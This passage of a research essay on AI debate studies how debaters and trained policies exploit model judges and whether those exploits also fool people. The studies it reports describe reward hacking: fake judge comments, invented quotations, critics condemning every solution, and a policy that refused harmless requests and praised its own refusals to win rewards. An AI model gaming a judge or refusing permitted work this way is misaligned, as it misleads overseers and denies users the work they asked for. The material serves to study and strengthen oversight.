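s² / (s² + e²)

of the winner's lead over the average argument is real. In the example this is 25/(25 + 210), or 11%, so about 5 points of a 50-point lead are real. With 250 verdicts on each argument the fraction would be 75%, and the winner would appear to succeed 49% of the time and really succeed 44% of the time. Noise thus has two effects on a test. It makes the attack look stronger than it is, and it makes the search weaker than it could be, because the researcher throws away better arguments in favor of luckier ones.

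The remedy is to judge the winning argument again, without changing it, and report only the new verdicts. Hu and Tang studied models that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scores better on a small test set. When the set had 16 items, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on items not used in the selection. With 256 items, the difference was 1 to 5 points. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 fresh items removed the bias on average, although a single estimate could still be off by about 6 points.

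The fresh samples needed in a debate test depend on the claim. Asking a model about the same text again at temperature 0 adds little, which is not a problem if the claim is only that this text fools this model. Researchers need new questions to show that a certain kind of argument fools the model, and judges that were not used to select the arguments to support a claim about judges in general.

A separate error arises when a model judges whether an attack has succeeded. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines tests of whether language models can be pushed into giving harmful answers, where a model judge flags the harmful ones. People checked 6,642 flagged answers. In one comparison, best-of-n had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest once the researchers multiplied its rate by the share of flags that people had confirmed. The formula for rare flaws explains why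 best-of-n scored so high at first. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, a search through 100 of them has a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. The paper recommends correcting success rates by the confirmed share and collecting several flagged answers before counting an attack as successful.

Debate researchers face the same problem if they use a model to decide which answers are wrong. Selecting the most persuasive arguments will tend to pick out true ones that this model mislabels as false, and the researchers will then believe that the judge was fooled when it was right. They can avoid this by using a reliable answer key, such as software tests or known answers to questions about a story.

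### Selected arguments before models and people

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested selected arguments on both kinds of judge. The questions came from the QuALITY reading test and had two possible answers, and the story was again hidden from the judges. In each round, a debater, which was a copy of GPT-4-Turbo, drafted 16 arguments, and a model that had not read the story picked the one it rated most persuasive. Choosing one argument from 16 applies about 1.8 nats of selection pressure. The consultants' arguments went through the same selection. Software marked which quotations really came from the story.

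| What the judge had to go on | Model judges correct | Human judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues tested the effect of persuasiveness in a tournament between 20 debaters, built from four language models with different amounts of selection or revision. More persuasive debaters gained more when arguing for the right answer than for the wrong one, and debates between them led a model judge to the truth more often. The result also held for models that had not done the selecting. In consultancy, however, selection made judges less accurate. The credulous judge that Michael criticized may be part of the reason, but even with the better-calibrated judge in the follow-up study, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024),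 training consultants to persuade did not improve accuracy.

In a debate, selection strengthens the honest side too. It can find a decisive passage in the story to support the true answer, but only passages that sound right to support the false one. This advantage depends on verified quotations. Khan and colleagues note that without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different story.

The human results are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence about attacks than they seem. People judged with 88% accuracy when reading arguments that had already gone through selection. Without a figure for unselected arguments, we can't tell whether selection helped or hurt them. The selector was also a model, and a search guided by human verdicts might have found arguments that work better on people. When Khan and colleagues examined the debates that people had judged wrongly, the most common cause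 was a weak case from the honest debater, usually because it had chosen poor quotations. This suggests that an attack may succeed because the honest side fails to answer it, even if the false argument is unremarkable.

### Selecting on both sides

In that experiment, each debater's arguments were selected without regard to the best possible reply. A 2026 study by the research group Arcadia Alignment takes replies into account. One model proposes a computer program, another criticizes it, and a judge gives the probability that the program is correct. For each problem, the researchers generated 50 programs and 50 critiques of each program. In a longer version, they added 20 rebuttals to each critique.

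The selection is nested, working backward from the last speaker. For each program, the researchers first select the critiques that lower the judge's score the most and calculate the program's expected score against them. They then select the program with the highest expected score. Suppose the judge scores program A at 0.9 and program B at 0.7 without a critic, and the most damaging critique lowers A to 0.2 but B only to 0.6. Nested selection picks B, whereas selection against the judge alone would pick A.

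The main measure was the share of selected programs that were correct. Khan and colleagues instead reported the accuracy of the verdicts. The share of correct selections is closer to what matters in training, where the reward determines which answers become more common.

On 10 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks, the researchers increased the number of programs to select from, n, from 1 to 20. The debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the judge was a smaller open model, Qwen3.6-35B. Without a critic, selection raised the proposer's win rate but lowered the share of correct programs, so over-optimization appeared at only 2 nats of selection. With a critic, more selection led to more correct programs instead, and a rebuttal improved the results further. Selecting the most damaging of 10 critiques was not significantly better than using an unselected one.

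Two other kinds of task gave different results. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, selection against the judge alone raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. On mathematical proofs in the programming language Lean, adding a critic improved results, but adding a rebuttal made them worse. Letting the proposer think for longer worked better than a debate of the same length on the proofs, but debate worked better on the other two tasks.

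It is surprising that a stronger critic didn't help, since debate is supposed to work by making each side search for the other's mistakes. A follow-up comment below the post partly explains this. Even for the unselected critic, the researchers averaged the judge's score over many critiques. This removes much of the noise from a program's score, and the comment reports that the effect was large. Selecting the most damaging critiques added little, except on the coding problems with a rebuttal.

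Arcadia Alignment also looked at individual problems. Selecting the critic helped on five of them, apparently because the strongest critiques worked out a specific input on which the program failed. On one problem where selection hurt, even the selected critic could not find such an input. In the published example of a successful critique, a weak critique left the judge's score for a wrong program at 0.59, and a strong one reduced it to 0. The strong critique gave the program's output for a certain input as 6 and the right answer as 4. The program was wrong, but the right answer is 5. (The task asks how many random steps it takes on average to visit both ends of a three-point line, starting in the middle. Reaching the first end takes 1 step, and getting from there to the other takes 4.) The judge reached the correct verdict because of a critique with an arithmetic error, which suggests that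 the same kind of confident calculation might also persuade it to reject a correct program.

### What ten problems can show

Ten problems are enough to show that a weak judge can steer even a short search toward wrong answers, but not how common the effect is. Zhou's 120 problems, where approval rose sharply and correctness hardly moved, make it less likely that the effect was a quirk of those ten. Arcadia Alignment had also chosen problems that Sonnet 4.6 solved at most 60% of the time, which leaves more wrong programs for the judge to prefer. The general trends were similar on 30 more problems, drawn at random from those across the three kinds of task that the model solved only some of the time.

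The finding about the critic is much weaker, because a small study can easily miss a real benefit. If the effect of a stronger critic varied from problem to problem with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the margin of error on the average of ten problems would be about 14 points either way. A gain of 10 points would matter a great deal in training, but this study would probably not detect it. The researchers also say that their results do not settle whether selecting the critic is useful, unnecessary or harmful.

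The small number of programs per problem is a further limit. With n = 20 and a pool of 50 programs, the three that the judge scores highest account for about 71% of selections, so the result on each problem depends largely on whether those three are correct. A pool of this size also has only a 5% chance of containing a program that hits a one-in-a-thousand flaw, so the critic's success at n = 20 is no evidence about the rarer flaws that a longer search would reach.

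A bigger study of this kind would be expensive. The 52,500 or so calls to the debaters cost about $500 per problem, while the judge cost only about $3, and every additional round multiplies the number of calls. More selection would also not test the risk that a debater learns a single trick that works on many problems, as it might in reinforcement learning, because best-of-n starts afresh on every problem.

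## Training and gradient search against a fixed judge

Unlike best-of-n selection, reinforcement learning trains the debater on the judge's verdicts, so a tactic that wins on one question can become more likely on other questions.

### How a verdict becomes a habit

At each training step, the model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers to each question in a batch, and the judge accepts or rejects each answer. The judge is usually frozen, meaning its parameters don't change. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, compares each answer's reward only with the rewards for other answers to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards to get the answer's advantage. It then adjusts the policy's parameters slightly to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those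 with a negative advantage less likely.

If the judge accepts a share q of eight answers to a question, each accepted answer has an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q).

This is about 1.6 if the judge accepts two of the eight and 0.5 if it accepts six. A false argument that the judge accepts therefore has more influence when the question is hard and few other answers succeed. The calculation does not depend on why the judge accepted an answer.

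The small adjustments compound. Suppose that one argument in 1,000 contains a trick that works on the judge, and each training step raises the odds of the trick by 5%. After about 140 steps half of all arguments contain it, and after 280 steps almost all of them do. Best-of-n selection can make an argument at most n times as common, but training has no such limit. Training can also reach arguments that the original model would practically never have written, because a policy that has learned a mild version of a trick is more likely to produce a stronger one by chance. But the judge can reward only what the policy writes, so each new version of the trick still has to occur by chance at least once.

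### A lone solver and a debater before the same judge

Kenton and colleagues (2026) tested whether an opponent prevents such habits. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The questions resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, and the judge could solve about 66% of them on its own. The policy started slightly below that level but soon surpassed the judge, as a new AI system might surpass the older one that supervises it.

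In the baseline, a lone solver wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. In the debate version, a critic wrote a reply before the judge decided. The solver and critic were the same policy with different instructions, and each could reason privately before writing. The judge gave eight independent verdicts on each transcript. If six favored the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results, except in a comparison run that rewarded a lone solver for correct answers.

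Kenton and colleagues measured the quality of the judge's verdicts with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. MCC shows the effect of hacking better than accuracy does. For example, if the policy gives 70 correct and 30 wrong answers, a judge that accepts 65 of the correct ones and 10 of the wrong ones has an accuracy of 85% and an MCC of 0.63. If the policy then learns to persuade the judge to accept 69 of the correct answers and 27 of the wrong ones, accuracy falls only to 72%, but MCC falls to 0.20 because the judge now accepts nearly everything and its verdicts contain little information.

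The solver trained without a critic learned to exploit the judge. Its reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell, and the solver's accuracy on new questions peaked and then declined. It used authoritative language, declared problems flawed, and added comments written as if they came from the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When the solver was trained with a critic, the judge's MCC remained stable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy leveled off at its peak instead of falling.

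| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new questions | Afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the lone solver | 72.6% | Declines |
| Judge reads a debate | 74.7% | Stays about level |
| True answers | 77.3% | Stays about level |

Debate thus closed about 45% of the gap between the judge's rewards and true answers. The two-percentage-point difference comes from three baseline runs and four debate runs, which used different word limits and instructions. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same question as independent evidence. The contrast after the peak matters more in practice. Without an answer key, developers could not tell when a lone solver had reached its best performance, so they would probably train it for too long.

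The experiment also supports the idea that a trick learned on one question carries over to others. When the policy trained on true answers, it earned much higher rewards on the training questions than on new ones. This gap was much smaller when it trained on the judge's verdicts, and cutting the training set to a fifth of its size widened the difference between the two cases. Kenton and colleagues suggest that mathematical skill is partly specific to each question, whereas the judge makes the same kinds of error across many questions. The policy may therefore need only a few questions on which a trick works to learn to use it everywhere.

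Two other remedies failed. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions led to faster hacking than asking it about one, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Making the solver write short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy, and accuracy later fell further. In preliminary runs, a frozen critic did no better than no critic. This result is in tension with Arcadia Alignment's finding that an unselected critic worked about as well as a selected one. Training may last long enough for a solver to learn what a frozen critic overlooks, while a search through 20 programs is too short for that, but neither experiment tested this explanation.

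### A critic that attacks the judge

Debate also adds a critic that can exploit the judge. In preliminary runs without word limits, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every question, because the judge favored long replies. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver's accuracy then collapsed. The main experiment therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the critic's reward if it exceeded the limit. This stopped the collapse but may also have kept the critic from explaining subtle mistakes.

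Even within the limits, critics wrote in bold and capital letters and demanded that the judge reject the solution because of a catastrophic flaw. The standard instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely did later, since it earned a reward only when the judge rejected the solution. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, it also learned to ignore that instruction. It ended up about as accurate as a solver with the usual instructions, presumably because solving the problem was an easier way to win.

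Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defense attorney who makes the strongest case regardless of guilt. Developers would keep only the solver's first answer after training, so a dishonest critique does no harm if it still leads to better solutions. But researchers testing the judge are looking for dishonest critiques that work. The critics' success showed that long, emphatic critiques could persuade this judge to reject correct answers, but it didn't show how sensitive people are to length.

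A second set of runs used a weaker judge, which could not reason before answering and had to keep its verdict under 50 words. Critics won against this judge by inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply made the verdicts more reliable and raised the solver's accuracy nearly to the level reached with the normal judge. Replies did not help with the normal judge, probably because one critique was already enough to keep its verdicts stable.

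Kenton and colleagues also tried rewarding the critic for leading the judge to the right verdict. The critic improved only slowly, although a separate test showed that it could learn to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. The judge may have changed its verdicts too rarely or too inconsistently for the critic to learn honest persuasion. This gives less reason to expect that better critics alone will correct a weak judge.

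In a concurrent experiment with a more worrying result, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained debaters based on the open model Qwen3-30B on competition problems from the MATH collection, with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The solver's accuracy rose, and debate did better than a lone solver but worse than training on true answers. In the longer version of the debate, however, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after about 50 steps because it increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution harshly. It often agreed with the solver at first, then attacked in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

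The solver kept improving while the judge got worse. This can happen because a training algorithm that compares answers with one another can learn from a judge that rejects most of them, as long as the judge rejects correct answers less often than wrong ones. If a judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, correct solutions still score higher on average. Its verdicts would be almost useless for deciding whether to trust any particular solution, though.

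Kenton and colleagues think the difference between the two experiments comes mainly from the difficulty of the problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems and judge most solutions to them, which they think is why Wells and colleagues handicapped it by limiting its private reasoning to 768 tokens (words or parts of words). In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, both the solver and the critic had much to learn about mathematics, so getting better at it was a practical way to earn more reward.

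This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by changing only the difficulty. Kenton and colleagues also used stronger models and updated all of the policy's parameters. Their word limit could matter as much as the difficulty, because their critics hacked the judge without it, and Wells and colleagues allowed critiques several times as long. The results from Wells and colleagues are also preliminary, because they ran each version only once.

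### Which flaw training finds first

A judge usually has many flaws, and training may exploit only one. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, showed how to predict which one. Their judges decided whether a policy's answer to a mathematics problem matched a reference answer. Earlier research had found that such judges sometimes accept text with no solution, such as a bare claim that the answer is correct. Lyu and colleagues studied 14 patterns of such text.

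They define a pattern's exposure as the number of times per training step that the judge is expected to reward it:

exposure = N × p × f,

where N is the number of answers the policy writes per step, p is the share of them that contain the pattern, and f is the share of those that the judge wrongly accepts. Researchers can measure p by sampling from the policy and f by showing the pattern to the judge, both before training begins.

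In one run, the policy wrote 256 answers per step. Pattern A appeared in 2.13% of them, and the judge accepted it 61% of the time. Pattern B appeared in only 0.59%, but the judge accepted it 90% of the time. Their exposures were

A: 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 ≈ 3.3

B: 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 ≈ 1.4.

Training exploited A first, at step 60, within the researchers' predicted range of 44 to 153. A test of the judge alone would instead have identified B as the greater danger.

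The main experiment had 36 runs with seven judges. The policy exploited a pattern in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's error rate alone predicted the first pattern in only 6 runs, and the policy's habits alone in 2. Six further runs used pairs of patterns like A and B, chosen so that exposure disagreed with one of these simpler predictions, and exposure correctly predicted the first pattern in all six.

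Across the four main judges, accuracy on ordinary answers predicted exploitation worse than chance. A judge with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the model it was made from, with 93.3% accuracy, was exploited in only one. The more accurate judge was much more likely to accept two of the patterns. Blocking a single flaw did not help much. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues automatically rejected the pattern that had worked before, and the policy exploited another one only 10 or 20 steps later.

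Exposure predicts the start of exploitation, but not always which pattern the policy ends up exploiting. In a second run with A and B, the policy again exploited A first but had switched to B by the end. Once most answers contain A, the judge accepts about 61% of the group, so B, which it accepts 90% of the time, still has a positive advantage. B can then take over if the policy still produces it occasionally, but in the first run the policy had already stopped producing it.

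The policy exploited patterns only on hard problems, which fits the formula for the advantage. The vulnerable judges initially accepted about a fifth of the answers to hard problems and almost two thirds of those to easy ones, so the advantage for a successful trick was about 2.6 times as large on the hard ones. This result is unwelcome because debate is meant for hard questions.

The predictions are impressive, but the setting was artificial. The policy was a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the patterns occurred naturally in only 19 of 174,760 answers. Lyu and colleagues raised the rates by including the patterns in an earlier round of training. Without this, total exposure would have been below 0.03 even if the judge had accepted every instance, and no pattern in the main runs won with an exposure below 1.92. If their timing formula holds that far outside the range they tested,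 it implies that exploitation would take more than 10,000 steps at natural rates. Their runs lasted 300 steps, so a similar run that showed no exploitation would be weak evidence that a judge is safe.

Lyu and colleagues did not study debates, but if the same reasoning applies to them, researchers should measure the judge's error rate after the opponent has replied, because a good reply makes a false argument less likely to succeed. They would also have to repeat the measurement for each new debater, since a new debater may often trigger a flaw in the judge that earlier debaters never did. They can calculate exposure only for patterns they already know about.

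### Tricks that work on other judges

A policy trained against one judge may learn habits that persuade only that judge, or habits that persuade others too. Arnesen and colleagues provided early evidence on this in 2024, when they trained versions of Llama 3 8B to debate questions from the QuALITY reading test. Their better-calibrated judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained on human verdicts from earlier studies. For each turn, a debater wrote two speeches and was trained to prefer the one that left the judge more confident in the debater's side.

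Training raised the debaters' win rate against other versions of themselves from 31% to 67%, and the judge became four percentage points more accurate. Consultants also became more persuasive, but without making the judge more accurate. Trained debaters quoted almost twice as much from the story, while trained consultants quoted less and mostly repeated themselves.

Arnesen and colleagues then showed the same speeches to GPT-4o, which had not been trained as a judge. Debaters' win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, so versions that were more persuasive to one judge were generally more persuasive to the other. For consultants, the correlation was only 0.51. This suggests that consultants had partly learned to exploit quirks of the judge they trained against, while debaters had learned more general skills. Both judges came from OpenAI, however, so a skill that works on both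 could still exploit a flaw they share. Rebuttal contributed little, since the judge was right 77% of the time in debate and 75% of the time when it read arguments for both sides from consultants who had not seen each other's.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that tricks learned against one judge can also work on others. They trained policies to answer general requests with no opponent, so the setting is closer to consultancy than to debate. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large model's scores as the ground truth, in this case those of the open model gpt-oss-120b. They trained smaller models to imitate these scores, then froze them and used them as judges. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first.

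The policies hacked every judge that scored answers without reasoning first. Their scores from the training judge approached the maximum, but their scores from the large model eventually fell. A larger judge only delayed this. With judges that reasoned first, the policies' scores from the large model also rose, slowly until 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. Based on these scores alone, reasoning appeared to have solved the problem.

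One such policy learned to fool both judges by refusing harmless requests and surrounding the refusals with text that justified and praised them. All of the more than 100 answers the researchers inspected followed this pattern. Rewriting the large model's instructions to warn against this trick did not help. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. On a set of creative writing tasks, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's answers to those of a much stronger model about 90% of the time.

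The smaller judges probably picked up the large model's flaw in training, because they had learned from its written reasoning as well as its scores. Judges that learned only from its scores agreed with it almost as often on ordinary answers, but policies trained against them did not learn to fool the large model. This difference in training does not explain why GPT-4.1 was vulnerable too. The trick may exploit something common in how language models read instructions.

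Liu and colleagues' results also show a risk in treating a stronger model's judgments as ground truth. The stronger model may correctly reveal that the policy is hacking the weaker one if training stops early, but with further training the policy may learn to fool both, so the stronger model no longer detects the hacking.

### Using the judge's own gradient

Reinforcement learning finds flaws by trying arguments and observing the verdicts. A researcher who has access to the judge's parameters can search more directly. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers and calculates the probability of each verdict from them. This calculation is differentiable, which means that calculus can determine how much a tiny change in each number would raise or lower the probability. If s(x) is the judge's score for an input x, a small change δ alters it by approximately

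∇s(x) · δ,

where ∇s(x) is the gradient, the list of the slopes for all the input numbers.

Suppose an argument has 500 tokens and the judge model represents each one with 4,000 numbers. One gradient calculation shows how a small change to each of these two million numbers would affect the verdict. A search that could see only the verdicts would need about two million trials to estimate the same effects one by one. Nobody can compute a gradient for a person's verdict. A human judge can read another version of the argument and give another opinion, but that reveals the effect of only one change. Outsiders face the same limit with a commercial model if its developer does not share the parameters.

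This search is harder for text than for images. A program can change a pixel's brightness slightly, but no word is slightly different from "fares" in the direction that the gradient indicates. The search has to return to real tokens, and the predicted improvement may disappear when it does. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) gives this as the reason gradient-based attacks on language models are brittle.

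Gradient search often produces meaningless strings because it maximizes the judge's score, with no reward for grammar or sense. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ sequences of ten tokens, and almost all of them are nonsense. The judge learned from text written by people or other models, so its scores for other sequences can be erratic, which gives the search many chances to find a string that scores well. A gradient search is therefore a stronger worst-case test than a search limited to natural text, but *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) considers natural text more realistic for studying what a policy would learn in training.

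The mostly meaningless strings found by gradient search are poor evidence about people. A reader who came across one in an argument about bus fares would probably find it odd and have no reason to change sides, so the flaw it exploits is most likely one that people don't share with the model. A failed search is also poor evidence that people would resist attacks, because their known weaknesses, such as belief bias, depend on what sentences mean, and a search through mostly meaningless text may never test them.

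Such a string still matters if the model itself is the overseer, but a debater is unlikely to discover it by chance, and a filter for unnatural text might catch it. Researchers can instead restrict the search to fluent text, which makes the search less powerful but more likely to produce something a person could find persuasive. Arguments from reinforcement learning are often fluent already, because the policy starts out writing like a person and training may not change that.

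## When an argument that fools a model also fools people

A fluent false argument that fools a model judge might also fool people, or it might exploit a flaw that people don't share. Researchers have to show the argument to people to find out, and what they learn depends on what they compare the argument with.

### Measuring transfer

Transfer to people is how much an attack chosen for its effect on a model shifts human verdicts. Suppose 40% of readers reach the wrong verdict in the bus-fare debate when the dishonest debater argues plainly. Researchers then generate 1,000 false arguments full of legal jargon and keep the one that a model judge scores highest. If 52% of readers reach the wrong verdict when the debater uses this argument, the transfer is 12 percentage points.

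The search may deserve little of the credit. If a random argument from the same 1,000 would have misled 49% of readers, the jargon accounts for 9 of the 12 points and the model's choice for only 3. If h is the share of readers who reach the wrong verdict, the two measures are

total shift = h(chosen attack) − h(unattacked version)

selection shift = h(chosen attack) − h(similar, unchosen attack).

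The total shift measures how much harm the attack does, while the selection shift shows whether the model's verdicts predict human ones, which a researcher needs to know before substituting the model for human judges. If every argument in the pool misleads people equally, the selection shift is zero even if the total shift is large.

Inferring that an argument that fools a model will also fool people requires four assumptions. People must share the flaw that the argument exploits. The search for attacks must find a shared flaw before it finds one that only the model has. The text must still read naturally to a person, and the opponent's reply must not undo the argument's effect. If each assumption held for 70% of attacks, independently of the others, all four would hold for only about a quarter of attacks.

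### Flaws that people share with an automated judge

The clearest evidence of shared flaws comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward usually comes from a model that imitates human ratings. The researchers trained models with about 7 billion parameters on two tasks: answering questions about QuALITY stories with a supporting argument, and writing programs. People then judged outputs from before and after training. Those who judged the arguments had three minutes and could read the story. The students who judged the programs had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

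For the stories, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One was trained on human verdicts on arguments of this kind, and the other on people's general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. A pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

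| Source of the reward | Wrong outputs people accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Model of verdicts on arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Model of general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two easiest software tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly changed how often the outputs were correct. The outputs from before training are similar to the later ones but unselected, so these increases of 18 to 24 points resemble selection shifts. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the wrong outputs misled people far less often, so the flaws in the rewards seem to be responsible rather than training itself.

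People's comments showed that the trained models had persuaded them by inventing more plausible evidence, such as statistics, and by arguing more consistently. The models' wrong programs often passed every test the students wrote. These programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the obvious errors that students looked for first. The students spent slightly longer on them than on the earlier programs but still made more mistakes.

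The software tests' results correlated with a person's verdict (0.59) nearly as closely as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). Much of one person's verdict is particular to that person, so the tests' correlation with the average verdict of many people would be higher, at about 0.59/√0.63 = 0.74. But these figures cover both right and wrong programs, and an attacker chooses only among wrong ones, where the correlation is probably lower.

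The story results have drawn serious criticism. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) inspected the code and found that the reward models never saw the story. The model in training saw only a shortened version, which lacked the information needed to answer about 86% to 88% of the questions. When they switched to a newer model and gave both it and the general reward model the full stories, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% in training and the reward hacking disappeared. The hacking also disappeared with the newer model and the shortened stories. They did not retest the other two settings or repeat the human study.

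The criticism casts doubt on whether ordinary training produces misleading arguments this readily. It matters less for whether arguments that fool a model also fool people, because the training did produce such arguments and people accepted them more often. A reward model that had not seen the story could reward only what sounded plausible, and the same arguments persuaded people who could look up the answer. Some of the increase in acceptance probably came from better writing, since the untrained model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Current debaters rarely make that mistake, so selecting among their arguments may have a smaller effect on people.

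### Images that fool networks and people

Wen and colleagues designed their rewards to imitate human judgment, but research on images shows that people can share flaws even with models not designed to imitate people. An adversarial image is a picture with many small pixel changes, chosen by a search to make an image classifier mislabel it.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) optimized such changes against ten classifiers, for example to make them label a cat as a dog. They blurred the classifiers' input to imitate the human eye, then showed the images to 38 people for about a fifteenth of a second. As a control, they turned the pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the picture. This kept the same amount of distortion but removed most of the pattern's effect on classifiers, so the control is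 a good example of a similar, unchosen attack.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment of the same design and size. People made more errors with the adversarial images than with the upside-down control, and the 95% interval for the difference was 4 to 9 percentage points.

Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and used much fainter changes. In one experiment, people saw two versions of the same photograph, such as an omelet, and chose the one that looked more like a cat. With the faintest changes, they picked the version that the search had pushed toward "cat" on 52% of trials, when guessing would give 50%. A classifier not used in the search picked it on 85.3%. In three experiments, the correlation across images between people's responses and the classifier's was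 between 0.13 and 0.29.

The kind of model used in the search also mattered. When people compared images from two types of classifier, they more often chose those from the type that relies more on shape, as human vision does. Attacks may therefore transfer better to people if the search uses a model that makes humanlike errors instead of the most accurate one.

Psychologists disagree about how strong this similarity is. Zhou and Firestone (2019) found in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that people can often anticipate how a machine will label an image made to fool it. Dujmović and colleagues (2020) replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that the agreement was weak and mostly reflected educated guesses from features such as color. Agreement fell to near chance when they controlled for the choice of images and answers. Even when several classifiers confidently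 gave an image the same label, people seldom agreed with it. The later experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues answer part of this objection because they used matched controls and faint changes to ordinary photographs.

Arguments differ from images in ways that limit the comparison. Neither omelet looks like a cat, so a tiny change to an image can decide which one people pick, while a debate usually contains evidence favoring one side. When people had to say what was in a picture, the faint changes caused few errors. Readers also take in an argument consciously, sentence by sentence, and may read an objection to it. The image studies show that searching for changes that fool models can turn up ones that influence people, though the effect on people can be very small, and they give no estimate for debates.

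### How far selection moves people

The effect of selection pressure on people depends on how closely their responses follow the model's. Give each candidate argument a model score m and a human effect h, which is its average effect on many readers. Measure both in standard deviations from the average argument. If m and h are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve and the relation between them is a straight line) with correlation r, the expected human effect of an argument with score m is

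E[h | m] = r × m.

Best-of-n selection picks the argument with the highest of n scores. On average, the highest of 20 scores is 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 1,000 is 3.24. If the scores correlate with the arguments' effect on people at r = 0.3, the chosen argument moves people by an average of 0.56 standard deviations at n = 20 and 0.97 at n = 1,000.

The shift may be small in percentage points. If arguments in the pool typically differ by 5 points in the percentage of readers they mislead, these shifts are 2.8 and 4.9 points, so generating fifty times as many arguments adds only about 2 points. With r = 0.6, both shifts and the difference between them double. Finding a judge whose errors resemble people's may therefore be more productive than searching longer with a poor substitute.

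Researchers have to measure r only on arguments for wrong answers. If arguments for right answers are included, a judge can agree with people mostly by recognizing which answers are right. Researchers who show each argument to only a few readers will underestimate r, because chance differences between readers hide part of the relation. A more basic problem is that the formula assumes the same relation holds for the highest scores as for ordinary ones, and a search deliberately picks the highest-scoring arguments, where that assumption is least reliable.

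### When a private flaw takes over

Suppose one argument in 1,000 triggers a private flaw that makes the model score it above any ordinary argument but has no effect on people. A short search will usually find no such argument, and the one it selects will also persuade people somewhat. A long search will usually find one, and the argument it selects will be no more persuasive to people than a random argument. The table shows the average shift in human verdicts, in standard deviations, for r = 0.3.

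| Arguments searched | Without the private flaw | With the private flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 200 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| 3,000 | 1.06 | 0.27 |

If the model had a single private flaw of fixed strength, the human shift would eventually recover, because a very long search could choose among many arguments that all trigger that flaw. The shift does not recover if longer searches keep finding rarer and stronger private flaws. This happens when the model's private errors have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than in a bell curve.

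Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this result. They write a score as V + X, where V is true value and X is error. For transfer, V can stand for the part of the model's response that people share, and X for its private error. Suppose that V and X are independent, X has a heavy tail, and extreme values of V are sufficiently rarer than extreme values of X. Then, as the required score t rises,

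E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V].

The arguments that pass a very high threshold are therefore, on average, no more persuasive to people than unselected ones. An extreme total can come from one enormous private error X, or from a large shared effect V combined with a moderate error. When the errors are heavy-tailed, the single enormous error is far more likely. If the tail of X instead falls off faster than any exponential, as in a bell curve, and V has no upper limit, then the average V of the arguments that pass keeps growing as the threshold rises.

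Limiting scores to probabilities does not stop best-of-n selection from picking arguments that exploit a flaw specific to the judge, because selection depends only on how the arguments rank. A flaw that puts an argument at the top has the same effect whether it raises the score from 0.98 to 0.99 or from 10 to 1,000.

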